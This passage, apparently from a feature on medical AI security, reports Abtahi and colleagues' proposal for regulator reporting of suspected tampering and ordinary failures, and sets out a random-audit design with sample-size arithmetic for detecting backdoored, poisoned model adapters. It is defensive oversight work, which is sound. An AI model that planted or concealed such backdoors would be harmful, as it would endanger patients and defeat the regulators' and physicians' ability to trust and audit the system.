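Estimating how often tampering occurs, compared with ordinary error, will require better records. Abtahi and colleagues want the FDA, EMA and other regulators to create a system for reporting suspected manipulation of medical AI. The system should also cover ordinary failures, because a count of attacks alone can't show what share of failures they cause. Companies would also have to state how many models they use, since a rise in reports might only mean that they had installed more.

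Each report should include which part of the system was at fault, how long the fault lasted, how many cases it affected and how somebody found it. "Cause unknown" should be an acceptable answer. Companies would also have to keep the faulty files, since overwriting a model to repair it destroys the evidence of whether anyone tampered with it. Drug companies already collect reports of suspected side effects without waiting for proof that the medicine caused them, and the same principle would work here.

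Incident reports would still miss backdoors that nobody has noticed. To find those, regulators or an industry body could audit a random sample of the adapters that companies actually use. Volunteers would be a poor sample, because companies with weak controls are the least likely to come forward. If the audit's checks detect 85% of poisoned adapters, it would have to examine 351 without finding one to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are poisoned:

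(1 − 0.01 × 0.85)³⁵¹ ≈ 0.05

Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take an audit of about 3,500 adapters. With a false positive rate of 2%, that audit would produce about 70 false alarms, and the smaller audit of about 350 adapters would produce about seven. Specialists would have to examine each one.

The auditors should test the same adapters for ordinary faults, such as poor results at one site or on one type of report. If they found 40 such faults among 3,500 adapters and no backdoors, most companies could reasonably spend any additional money on better test data. Two or three confirmed backdoors would be a reason to screen every adapter that affects how quickly a physician sees a report, even if ordinary faults were more than ten times as common.
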